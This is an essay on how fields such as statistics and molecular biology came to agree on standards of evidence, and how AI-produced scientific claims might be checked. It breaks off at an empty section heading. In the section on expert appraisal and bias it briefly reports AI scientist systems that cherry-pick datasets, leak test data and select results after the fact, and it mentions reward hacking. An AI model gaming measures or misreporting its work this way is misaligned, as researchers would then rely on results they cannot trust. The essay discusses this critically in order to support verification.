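# How new sciences decided what counts as evidence, and how AI discoveries can be checked

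## Why some scientific claims cannot be checked by any expert

A standard of evidence is a research community's shared rule about what test a claim must pass before others build on it. Mathematicians have long asked for a proof that colleagues can follow line by line, and experimental scientists usually want a result that a second laboratory can reproduce. In an established field, these rules attract little attention because a specialist can judge a claim fairly by reading the paper and looking at the data. They matter much more when a science is so new that the relevant expertise does not exist yet, or when results come from an instrument or computer program whose workings experts cannot inspect. Statisticians, molecular biologists and physicists have faced this problem in the past hundred years. Researchers now face it again with AI findings, meaning scientific or mathematical claims whose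 central idea, proof or analysis came from an AI system.

### Four reasons why inspection fails

Some arguments are too long to read. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to paint any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Its 1976 proof relied on a computer to work through more cases than a person could reasonably check by hand, although a mathematician could understand any one of them.

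A signal may also be detectable with only one kind of instrument. In the early 1980s a team of physicists studied "charmed" particles, which decay almost as soon as they form, in photographs from a bubble chamber at Stanford. The chamber was a tank of liquid hydrogen in which passing particles left trails. A sceptic with an ordinary laboratory could not check the result from scratch, because that required an accelerator and a detector of similar power.

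In other cases, each claim can be tested, but there are too many for experts to test them all. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced some 200 million predictions. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that this is far more than laboratories can test, so it is unclear which predictions anyone will ever test.

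A claim is hardest to check when scientists have no accepted theory for determining whether it is true. One example is the claim that fish feel pain. Biologists can record nerve signals and watch how an injured fish behaves, but they do not agree on which physical processes give rise to feeling, so two biologists can accept all the same measurements and still disagree about whether the fish is in pain.

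These obstacles need different remedies. A computer may be able to go through an argument that is too long for a person, and a quick screening test may help when there are too many claims to check, but neither would help much with the question about fish.

### Hardwig on knowledge that rests on trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists, like outsiders, have to take some scientific claims on trust. Suppose person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing it. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not gather the evidence or judge its quality, and might not understand it. Otherwise, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the share would grow as the society learned more.

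B's reasons bear only on A's competence, though. The case for the claim is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence than it was before, so a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig says that working scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong. A physicist who insisted on personally assessing every accepted belief in the field would never reach the research front. Hardwig's main example is the Stanford experiment on charmed particles, as described by William Bugg, one of the paper's 99 authors. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took the team about 50 person-years, and collecting data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that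 involved charm. Many of the paper's authors would not have known how a given number in it was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig concedes that particle physics is an extreme case, but the paper was not unusual within that field. One leading journal published 42 articles on elementary particles over three months in 1983, and only five had a single author.

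When no individual holds all the evidence for a result, Hardwig offers two accounts of who knows it. Either a person can know it "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. Both accounts require that each piece of the evidence be held by someone in the network, and for practical purposes this condition matters more than the choice between them.

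That condition is less secure for an AI finding. In the Stanford team, a colleague who doubted a number could ask the person who had produced it. Mo argues that scientists accept one another's imperfect explanations because unreliable people lose their reputations, colleagues can exclude those who commit misconduct, and anyone can ask a follow-up question. An AI system has no career to lose, and its explanation may not match how it reached its answer. If Hardwig's chain ends at such a system, others must be able to examine the evidence without relying on the system's own account.

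### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman thought Hardwig had overstated how blindly non-experts must trust experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree, without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by the experts' peers, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

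Goldman had human experts in mind. When the source is an AI system, the first three of his kinds of evidence become much weaker, signs of bias become harder to interpret, and the track record weakens least.

**Arguments.** A novice can rarely judge an expert's premises directly, but Goldman suggests that the novice can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also be a sign of knowledge, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without it. This warning almost always applies to a language model, since its wrong answers are as fluent and prompt as its right ones. An argument that someone can check step by step is just as useful whether a person or a model wrote it.

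**Agreement.** Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why counting heads can mislead. Suppose that expert X accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. X's acceptance then multiplies the odds in favour of a hypothesis by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The further weight that a second expert, Y, adds is the ratio

P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the hypothesis is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the hypothesis is false).

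If Y is as reliable as X and reaches a view separately, this ratio is also 4, and the two together multiply the odds by 16. If Y is a disciple who accepts whatever X accepts, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and Y doesn't change the odds. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided the 40% is the same for true and false hypotheses. Ten runs of one AI model, or several models trained on much the same text, may come close to this situation. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that one of them would have rejected a claim that another wrongly accepted. The useful kind of agreement is convergence, which is agreement between methods whose likely errors are different.

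For people, **appraisal by other experts** includes degrees and professional accreditation, which show that established members of a field found the holder competent in its methods. An AI system has test scores and sometimes reviewers' verdicts. Sakana's AI Scientist, for example, generated papers and got through peer review for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The value of such a verdict depends on what the reviewers could see. Mo reports that Luo and colleagues evaluated two open-source systems of this type and found that they picked favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, misused performance measures and selected results after the fact. A reader could easily miss all of these problems in the finished paper, and the evaluators needed the code and logs of the whole process to detect them.

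**Signs of bias** are often the easiest thing for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The same reasoning applies to a company that announces a discovery by its own AI, because the company gains from the announcement. But a funding statement would not alert a reader to tendencies that training may have left in the AI itself. For example, Mo lists "reward hacking" among the known failures, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

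Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge this record because some statements they can't check at one time become checkable later. In 2001, hardly anyone could have worked out whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method, even if the novice has no idea what it is. The same reasoning applies to an opaque program, but developers sometimes change a model without notice, so its record may belong to a version no longer in use. The novice also has to wait until the answers can be checked, which may never happen in a field with no accepted theory of what a right answer looks like.

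### Finding a result and justifying it

None of this requires anyone to understand how an AI system reached its result. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how others evaluate it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists could evaluate the structure without assessing the dream. Mo applies the distinction to a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians who study knots. Neural networks picked out patterns that suggested conjectures, and the mathematicians proved theorems. Once they had the proofs, it no longer mattered that nobody could follow what the networks had done.

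The distinction is less clean outside mathematics, as Luo and colleagues' cases show. If a program tries a thousand analyses and reports the best one, the number of attempts is part of the discovery's history, but it also affects how strong the evidence is. A reader who knows only the final analysis cannot tell whether the effect is real or due to chance. Some of the history therefore has to count as evidence when a result rests on data, which is why Mo asks for automatic records of AI agents' actions in fields that have no equivalent of proof.

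Separating discovery from justification is most useful where an answer is easier to check than to find, as in factorisation. Splitting 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) takes twenty-three attempts, ending with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Searching this way, every two digits added to the number make the range to search about ten times larger, while the multiplication gets only slightly longer. The check is the same whether the factors came from a great mathematician, a lucky guess or a machine. Goldman's everyday example is a broken air conditioner. Most people cannot say what would fix it, but they can see that it runs again after the repair.

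Many scientific claims are no easier to check than to make. An independent check of the Stanford measurement would have cost roughly as much as the measurement itself. A claim that a drug has no rare side effects may take far longer to test than to make.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI has made scientific claims much easier to produce. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that the human role in some projects can shrink to setting the goal, prompting the system and supervising it. Checking claims has not become easier to the same degree. Mo estimates that the gap between producing claims and checking them could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate deserves little weight because Mo assumes that scientific output grows as fast as the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and that human capacity to check stays constant and gets no help from machines.

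The pressure is easier to see at arXiv, the online repository where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the repository's submissions for three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
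| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice now is. Before AI, papers took so long to write that most authors stayed well below any such limit.

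arXiv's volunteer moderators do not referee papers. They screen them for originality, scholarly form and interest, so the overload has appeared before anyone tries to establish whether the results are true. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of dense AI-written ones. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, and that sound papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

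The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, a record, although a single month cannot show how many there would have been without the limit. The limit is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of tying how much science enters the record to the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare. Avasthi argues that it should depend on how much science people are doing, and adds that even rejected papers use up an author's allowance. The objection has some force against a flat limit that treats careful and careless authors alike. Without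 any limit, though, readers would be the ones short of time, because they would have more papers to sort.

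## Field trials and drug trials: how statistics made experimental design a source of trust

Early in the twentieth century, brewers and agricultural scientists also faced claims that no expert could settle by looking. If a new barley outyielded an old one on four plots, even an experienced farmer could not see whether the variety or the soil had made the difference. Statisticians devised methods that let a reader who knew nothing about barley usefully ask how the experimenter decided which plot got which variety, and how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

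### Small samples at Guinness

William Sealy Gosset worked for the Guinness brewery in Dublin and published under the name "Student". One of his early papers dealt with errors in counting yeast cells, according to the encyclopedia entry *Gosset, William Sealy*. Zabell, a statistician at Northwestern University, counts 14 papers by Gosset in *Biometrika*, the journal that Karl Pearson co-founded and edited.

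The most important of them, Student's *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), is about experiments that are impractical to repeat many times. To judge how far a sample's average might lie from the true average, researchers usually took the sample's standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the values scatter. They divided it by √n, where n is the number of observations, and consulted a table of the normal, bell-shaped curve. This works well for large samples, but with only four observations, s may be badly wrong. Four values can happen to fall close together, which makes their average look much more precise than it is.

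Student allowed for this by studying the ratio

z = (sample average − true average) / s.

For normally distributed measurements, the frequency of each value of z is proportional to (1 + z²)^(−n/2). The formula doesn't contain the true standard deviation of the whole population, which the researcher doesn't know, so the sample is enough. (The modern t-test uses the same curve with z multiplied by √(n − 1).)

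One of Student's examples compared two forms of a sleeping drug in ten patients. On average they slept 1.58 hours longer with the second form, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.17 hours, so z was about 1.35. The older method would put the odds against so large an advantage arising by chance at about 100,000 to 1. Student's curve puts them at roughly 700 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

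Student admitted that one step of the derivation lacked a proof, but also tested the result in practice. Student wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them and drew 750 samples of four. The average of all 3,000 was known, so Student could calculate how far each sample's average was from it. The observed values of z followed the predicted curve closely. Anyone could have repeated this check with cards, without following the algebra.

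### Fisher's tables and layouts

Ronald Fisher joined the agricultural station at Rothamsted, north of London, in 1919 and worked with biologists who needed answers from small experiments. In the preface to *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he wrote that using the existing theory of very large samples on such experiments was like firing a cannon at a sparrow and missing. The book gave laboratory workers recipes and tables. A biologist could calculate one number from the data, then look up how often chance would produce a number that large in a sample of that size.

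A table could not make up for a badly arranged experiment, however. Soil fertility varies across a field, often in ways that nobody has mapped, and a variety planted in better ground will look like the better variety. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) set out how to deal with this in advance. Replication means growing each variety on several plots, to show how much yields vary even when plots are treated alike. Blocking means dividing the field into small areas of fairly even soil and growing every variety in each, so that varieties are compared with their neighbours. Randomisation means using chance, such as shuffled cards or a table of random numbers, to decide which plot within each block gets which variety.

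Replication and blocking were easy to justify to a farmer, but randomisation was harder because it meant deliberately giving up control over the layout. Fisher explained randomisation using an experiment with cups of tea.

### Eight cups of tea

According to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, Fisher's colleague Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher thought this was impossible, and the chemist William Roach suggested a test. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a chapter reprinted from *The Design of Experiments*, explains the test's design but doesn't report how the lady did.

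The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and presents them in random order. The lady knows that there are four of each kind and has to pick out the four with milk first. She could choose the first cup in 8 ways, the second in 7, the third in 6 and the fourth in 5, which makes 1,680 sequences. The order of choosing does not matter, and each set of four can be chosen in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 different sets. Only one of them is right, so a person with no ability would have a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect score.

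| Milk-first cups picked correctly | Sets of four | Chance with no ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

Suppose she gets three right. There are 16 ways to do that, because she can miss any of the four correct cups and replace it with any of the four wrong ones. Fisher adds the one way of getting all four right, which gives 17 of the 70 possible choices, or 24%. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen if there were no real effect. He has to include the better score because three right would be no evidence of skill if people who were guessing rarely got three but often got four. For a perfect score the p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%.

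Fisher called the assumption of no ability the null hypothesis. An experiment can discredit it but never prove it, since a lady who fails the test may still have a slight ability that eight cups were too few to reveal. The p-value is not the probability that she was guessing, which also depends on how common the ability is.

The figure of 1/70 holds only if a lady without the ability is equally likely to match any arrangement of cups, which is why the experiment needs randomisation. Suppose that all the milk-first cups also had sugar in them and the others did not. She could sort the cups perfectly by sweetness and would then only have to guess which group was which, so her chance of a perfect score would be one in two. The experimenter can't solve this by making the cups identical in every other way, because the china varies in thickness, the tea gets stronger in the pot, and there are endless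 other possible differences.

Fisher lets all those differences stand. They might completely determine which four cups she will call milk-first, perhaps the four thickest. But if a shuffled pack of cards decides which four cups get the milk first, the chance that it picks those same four is exactly 1 in 70. Neither the experimenter nor a reader needs to know that thickness mattered, provided the shuffling was honest and the two groups were treated the same afterwards, with no hints from the person serving the tea, for example.

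The calculation also depends on counting every attempt. Fisher notes that two perfect scores in ten repetitions would be convincing, since the chance of getting at least two by luck is below 1%. But the chance of getting at least one by luck is about 13%. An experimenter who reported only that one and left out the other nine attempts could still give its probability as "1 in 70". Fisher called leaving out the failures illegitimate.

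### Student's case for balanced layouts

Gosset, who wrote as "Student", never accepted that the plots in a field trial should be arranged at random. In a paper that *Biometrika* published in 1938, after his death, he argued that a careful experimenter could do better by deliberately balancing the layout.

An example shows why this was a serious objection. Suppose eight strips of land lie side by side, each naturally yielding one unit more than the last, and two varieties, A and B, are equally good. Planting them alternately, ABABABAB, puts B ahead by one unit on average, because B gets the better strip in each pair. The order ABBAABBA gives both varieties the same average. A random draw picks one of 70 layouts, as with the tea, and in 24 of them one variety comes out at least two units ahead. The layout AAAABBBB would put B ahead by four. Student thought it pedantic to use a layout that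 the experimenter could already see was likely to mislead.

Fisher replied that the experimenter seldom knows the soil that well. A balanced layout removes the effect of the slope it was designed for, but other patterns in the soil may line up with the layout, and the data then provide no sound estimate of the remaining error. If the balancing works, the usual calculation overstates the error and can hide a small real difference. Student conceded this last point but thought the greater accuracy was worth it.

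Blocking resolves much of the disagreement. If the experimenter pairs neighbouring strips and tosses a coin within each pair, the slope can never put one variety ahead by more than one unit. But four coin tosses allow only 16 layouts, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/70 to 1/16. Student's argument is a good one for a brewer who knows the land and has to choose a barley. Randomisation is better when the results have to convince strangers, because strangers then don't have to rely on the experimenter's judgement of the soil.

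### Neyman and Pearson on missed effects

Fisher's test needs only the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, argued that there is no question to test unless the researcher is prepared to consider alternative hypotheses (Neyman and Pearson, 1928). They later treated a test as a decision rule with two error rates. An error of the first kind rejects a true null hypothesis, and an error of the second kind fails to reject a false one. Neyman (1957) defines the power of a test as the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true, and recommends using power to choose a test, design an experiment and interpret the results.

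A variation on the tea experiment shows why power matters. A coin toss decides separately for each of eight cups whether the milk goes in first, and we accept the lady's claim if she gets at least seven right. Someone who is guessing will pass 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. But a lady who can tell the difference, and is right about four cups in five, will pass only half the time, so failing would be very weak evidence against her. With 16 cups and a pass mark of 12, the guesser's chance of passing is still just under 4%, while hers rises to 80%.

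Fisher held that errors of the second kind have no meaning in a simple test of significance, because "she has some ability" is too vague a hypothesis to yield any probabilities and only the null gives exact expectations. Neyman's answer was to calculate the power separately for each degree of ability. That seems right for planning an experiment, and Fisher himself expressed much the same idea, without quantifying it, when he wrote that a larger experiment is more sensitive. Fisher had a better point about interpretation, since an error rate describes how a rule performs over many uses, while a scientist with one surprising result usually wants to know what to make of that result.

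Later textbooks often merged the two approaches without mentioning the dispute. Students learned to calculate Fisher's p-value and then reject or accept a hypothesis as if following Neyman and Pearson's rule, often without calculating the test's power.

### How 0.05 became a convention

A significance threshold is the p-value below which a field agrees to treat a result as more than chance. The usual threshold, 0.05, grew out of an older rule of thumb. Scientists used to report the "probable error", the distance from the average within which half of all deviations fall, and Student wrote in his 1908 paper that three times this distance would count as significant for most purposes. In his 1925 book, Fisher pointed out that three probable errors are about the same as two standard deviations. A deviation larger than that, in either direction, occurs by chance about once in 22 trials. The exact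 limit for 1 in 20 is 1.96 standard deviations, and Fisher called it "convenient" to use this as the cutoff.

Fisher wrote in 1926 that he personally preferred to set a low standard of significance at 5%, though others might prefer 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 (reproduced in the blog post *On Significance (-1949)*, 2024). He used the threshold to decide which results deserved more attention. He would regard a fact as experimentally established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach that level. In the tea-tasting chapter, he likewise ruled out relying on any single experiment, however significant, because a one-in-a-million chance result will still occur about once in a million trials.

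Convenience probably explains much of what followed, because Fisher's tables listed results for a few round probabilities, which made it easier to state that p was below 0.05 than to work out its value. PharmTech, a pharmaceutical trade magazine, quotes a later text that calls 5% and 1% "simply a working convention". By 1956 Fisher was writing that no scientist uses one fixed level year after year in all circumstances, but many journals had come to expect almost exactly that. Some fields later changed the threshold, and geneticists who run a million tests at once need a much lower one.

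### The streptomycin trial

Drug trials had a further problem that Fisher's tea experiment did not, because doctors cared which patient got which treatment. Many nineteenth-century trials gave the treatment to every second patient, and Matthews (2026) traces how often investigators described this as random. A doctor who knows the next patient will get the new drug can hold back a hopeless case or wait for a promising one. In a British trial of serum for pneumonia in the early 1930s, investigators put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting the serum on them. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote such a damning report that the Medical Research Council (MRC) kept it even from the investigators.

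The MRC used a different method when it tested streptomycin, a new antibiotic, against tuberculosis of the lungs. Some patients recovered without any drug, so a few cures would prove little. Britain could afford only a small supply of streptomycin. The trial compared streptomycin plus bed rest with bed rest alone, then the standard treatment.

Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate series of treatment assignments for each sex at each hospital, and put them in sealed, numbered envelopes. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient. Neither the investigators nor the coordinator knew the order, according to the scheme, which Yoshioka (1998) reprints in *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin*. The James Lind Library, which collects records of how medicine has tested treatments, regards the *Medical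 Research Council (1948)* report as a landmark mainly because it described these precautions in detail.

Concealing the next assignment from doctors removes both the temptation to cheat and the temptation to overcompensate for possible bias. *The problematic history of randomised controlled trials Part 2* (2026), also by Matthews, observes that a doctor who knows the next assignment may be swayed by the fear of being biased. An honest doctor may overcompensate and distort the groups in the other direction.

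John Crofton coordinated the trial at the Brompton Hospital in London. In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, Crofton (2004) recalls that three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays and bacteriologists tested the sputum without knowing which treatment a patient had received. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone. Crofton gives 15 deaths in the bed-rest group, but 14 fits the death-rate ratio of 3.70 in Armitage (2009), *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*. Armitage's reanalysis gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.001. X-rays improved in 51% of the streptomycin group and 8% of the controls, according to Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*.

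The trial also revealed the drug's main weakness. Many patients improved and then deteriorated as their bacteria became resistant. Over the next six months, deaths in the two groups were nearly equal, at 8 and 9 by Crofton's count. The MRC's next trial added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that resistance appeared in 70% of cases with streptomycin alone and in at most 9% with the combination.

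Hill and Fisher had different reasons for randomising. Matthews finds that Hill wanted to keep doctors from influencing the groups and showed little interest in the theory, even though random allocation also guards against differences between patients that nobody has thought of. Hill's own textbook defended alternation until its 1955 edition. The Royal Statistical Society's *Randomisation in Clinical Trials* quotes Hill as later saying that the early articles left out the word "randomization" because it might have scared doctors off. Yoshioka adds a political reason. Patients and their doctors were pressing the government for the drug, and the envelopes meant that clinicians didn't have to choose who would get it. The method therefore won acceptance partly because it was fair and easy to use, and few of the doctors who relied on it needed to understand the probability theory.

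### When the threshold outlived the design

Over the following decades, the p < 0.05 threshold spread to fields that dropped many of the conditions that gave it meaning. A researcher could measure several outcomes, try several analyses, stop collecting data when the result looked good and publish only the results that met the threshold. A researcher who does this is like the tea experimenter who reports one success out of ten, but may not notice doing it.

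In 2011, the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn used simulations to measure how often flexible analysis produces false positives. They let a hypothetical researcher do four common things: choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, decide whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. When there was no real effect, the researcher could still get a statistically significant result 61% of the time, instead of 5%.

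Low power increases the share of published findings that are false, even when researchers follow the rules. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, with a power of 50% and a significance threshold of 0.05. They will detect 50 of the true ideas and get about 45 false positives from the other 900. If journals print only significant results, nearly half of the published findings will be false.

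In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies, usually with the original materials. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals. Critics pointed out that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because the second study can also miss a real effect or differ in some way that matters. The general shrinkage is harder to explain this way, since chance in the replications should have made effects look larger as often as smaller.

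Newer projects have found similar problems elsewhere. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, involving more than 50 research teams, reported on repeats of 47 biomedical experiments from Brazilian laboratories. Between 15% and 45% held up, depending on the criterion for success. SCORE, a much larger project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, published its replications in 2026. Its teams tested claims from 164 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about half of the papers replicated. The typical effect was less than half its original size. The projects sampled different kinds of work and defined success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but none of them suggests that a published p-value below 0.05 is enough by itself to rely on a result.

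### Preregistration

One response has been preregistration, in which researchers file a dated, public plan before they see the data. The plan states the hypothesis, the sample size, the main outcome and the analysis. Readers can then tell which test the researchers planned and which they thought of later. The United States opened a public register of clinical trials in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

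In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials had reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After trial registration became standard, 2 of 25 did. Registration may not account for the whole drop, because other things changed over the same years, including the ordinary care that new treatments were compared with.

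Some journals go further with "registered reports", for which they review the plan and promise to publish the study whatever it finds. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' first hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

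A preregistered plan helps only if someone compares it with the finished paper. In 2023 a group of psychologists reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of replication attempts had succeeded when laboratories used preregistration, large samples and other careful practices. The journal retracted the paper the next year, partly because the group had wrongly stated that they had preregistered the analysis behind its main claim. Other researchers discovered this by reading the deposited plans.

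## Early molecular biology: how DNA was accepted as the genetic material

Between 1944 and the late 1950s, biologists came to accept that genes are made of DNA. Statistics played little part in this discovery, one of the biggest of the period, because the main experiments had effects that were plain to see, such as a harmless bacterium becoming deadly. It was harder to tell which substance had caused the change, since any sample of DNA might contain a trace of something else. No single experiment removed that doubt, and biologists accepted the claim after several methods, each open to a different mistake, gave the same answer.

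### Why neither geneticists nor chemists could settle it

In 1940, geneticists could work out where on a chromosome a gene lay by crossing fruit flies or maize plants, but these experiments could not show what the gene was made of. Biochemists knew that chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, but they could not tell from chemical analysis alone which of the two carries heredity. According to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*, the ideal experiment was to purify one of the substances from one organism, put it into another and look for a change that the descendants inherited. This looked impossible because living things did not seem to take up genetic material from their surroundings.

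Most biologists expected genes to be made of protein, because proteins are enormously varied. DNA contains only four kinds of chemical unit, called bases: adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine. The chemist Phoebus Levene, of the Rockefeller Institute in New York, had proposed that the four repeat in a regular pattern along the molecule. A molecule like that might help to hold a chromosome together, but it could not store information, because the order of its bases would never vary. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, called DNA "so stupid a substance".

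### Avery's purification

Progress came from experiments on pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Its types differ in the chemistry of their capsules, sugary coats that protect them from immune cells. A strain that has lost its capsule is harmless. In 1928 the British medical researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with live Type II bacteria that had no capsules, together with heat-killed Type III bacteria. Many of the mice died, and their blood contained live bacteria with Type III capsules. The living bacteria had acquired a trait from the dead ones and passed it on to their descendants.

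Oswald Avery, also at the Rockefeller Institute, had built his career on the differences between these types and at first suspected poor controls. His own colleagues then repeated the result in mice, later in test tubes, and by 1932 with a filtered extract that contained no cells, so some chemical in the extract had to be responsible. Avery, MacLeod and McCarty (1944) identified the chemical as DNA in *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation*.

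The team grew Type III bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres and killed them at 65°C, which also destroyed an enzyme in the cells that would have broken down the active substance. They washed the dead cells, extracted the substance with a bile salt and shook the solution with chloroform to remove protein. They used a bacterial enzyme to digest what was left of the capsules, then removed the enzyme with more chloroform. They added alcohol drop by drop until the active substance separated into fibres that wound around the stirring rod. A whole batch yielded 10 to 25 milligrams.

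To identify the fibres, the team tried to destroy their activity with enzymes. Trypsin and chymotrypsin, which digest proteins, had no effect, nor did an enzyme that digests RNA, DNA's chemical relative. Nobody had yet purified an enzyme that digests DNA, so the team used crude mixtures from animals and bacteria. They tested each mixture for several kinds of enzyme, including one that breaks down known samples of DNA.

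| Crude preparation | Removes phosphate groups | Splits a test fat | Breaks down DNA | Destroys transforming activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog intestine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rabbit bone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pig kidney | yes | no | no | no |
| Burst pneumococci | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog and rabbit serum | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two columns match in every row. Heating the sera gave a second comparison. Dog serum stopped breaking down DNA after half an hour at 60°C, while rabbit serum had to be heated to 65°C. Each serum stopped destroying the transforming activity at the same temperature at which it stopped breaking down DNA. The fat-splitting enzyme showed the reverse pattern, surviving 60°C much better in dog serum than in rabbit serum.

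The team also measured how little of the substance was enough to transform bacteria. The test tubes contained antibodies that made bacteria without capsules clump and sink, so a cloudy tube was a sign of transformation. With 0.01 micrograms, all four tubes showed transformation, and with 0.003 micrograms, two of the four did. The paper gives the smaller amount as a concentration of one part in 600 million. The transformed bacteria later yielded far more of the substance than the team had put in, so the cells were copying it along with the capsule.

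Avery wrote privately to his brother that the substance "may be a gene". In the paper, he and his co-authors were more guarded, conceding that the activity might come from a minute amount of some other substance attached to the DNA.

### Mirsky's objection

Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at the same institute, had supplied the known DNA for the enzyme tests. He also became the most prominent critic of the claim. *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) recounts his argument that the preparation might contain a little protein, which might be what transformed the bacteria. The available chemical tests could miss up to 5% protein, and trypsin might fail to digest a protein wrapped in DNA.

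Avery's own figures support Mirsky's first point. Pure DNA contains 1.69 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus by weight. Proteins are about 16% nitrogen and contain very little phosphorus, so adding 5% protein would raise the ratio to about 1.79. Avery's four preparations ranged from 1.58 to 1.75, a spread wider than the shift from the added protein. The more sensitive antibody tests gave only faint reactions.

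The small dose did not rule out Mirsky's objection either. Even at 99.99% purity, the 0.003 micrograms would have contained more than three million protein molecules of ordinary size. However much Avery's colleagues purified the DNA, a critic could argue that some protein might remain.

The Rockefeller group purified the transforming material further. Rollin Hotchkiss, who had joined the group, estimated that no more than 0.02% of it was protein. Maclyn McCarty also isolated an enzyme that digests DNA and found that tiny amounts of it destroyed the material's ability to transform bacteria. This showed that transformation needed intact DNA, but a protein that worked only when attached to DNA would have given the same result. In 1951 Hotchkiss used DNA to transfer penicillin resistance, so the effect was not limited to capsules.

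At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, the French biologist André Boivin reported transforming a different bacterium. Mirsky repeated his doubts, and Boivin answered that the burden of proof now lay with those who believed genes were made of protein. But other laboratories could not repeat Boivin's result, so his claim was weaker than it looked.

### Hershey and Chase's blender

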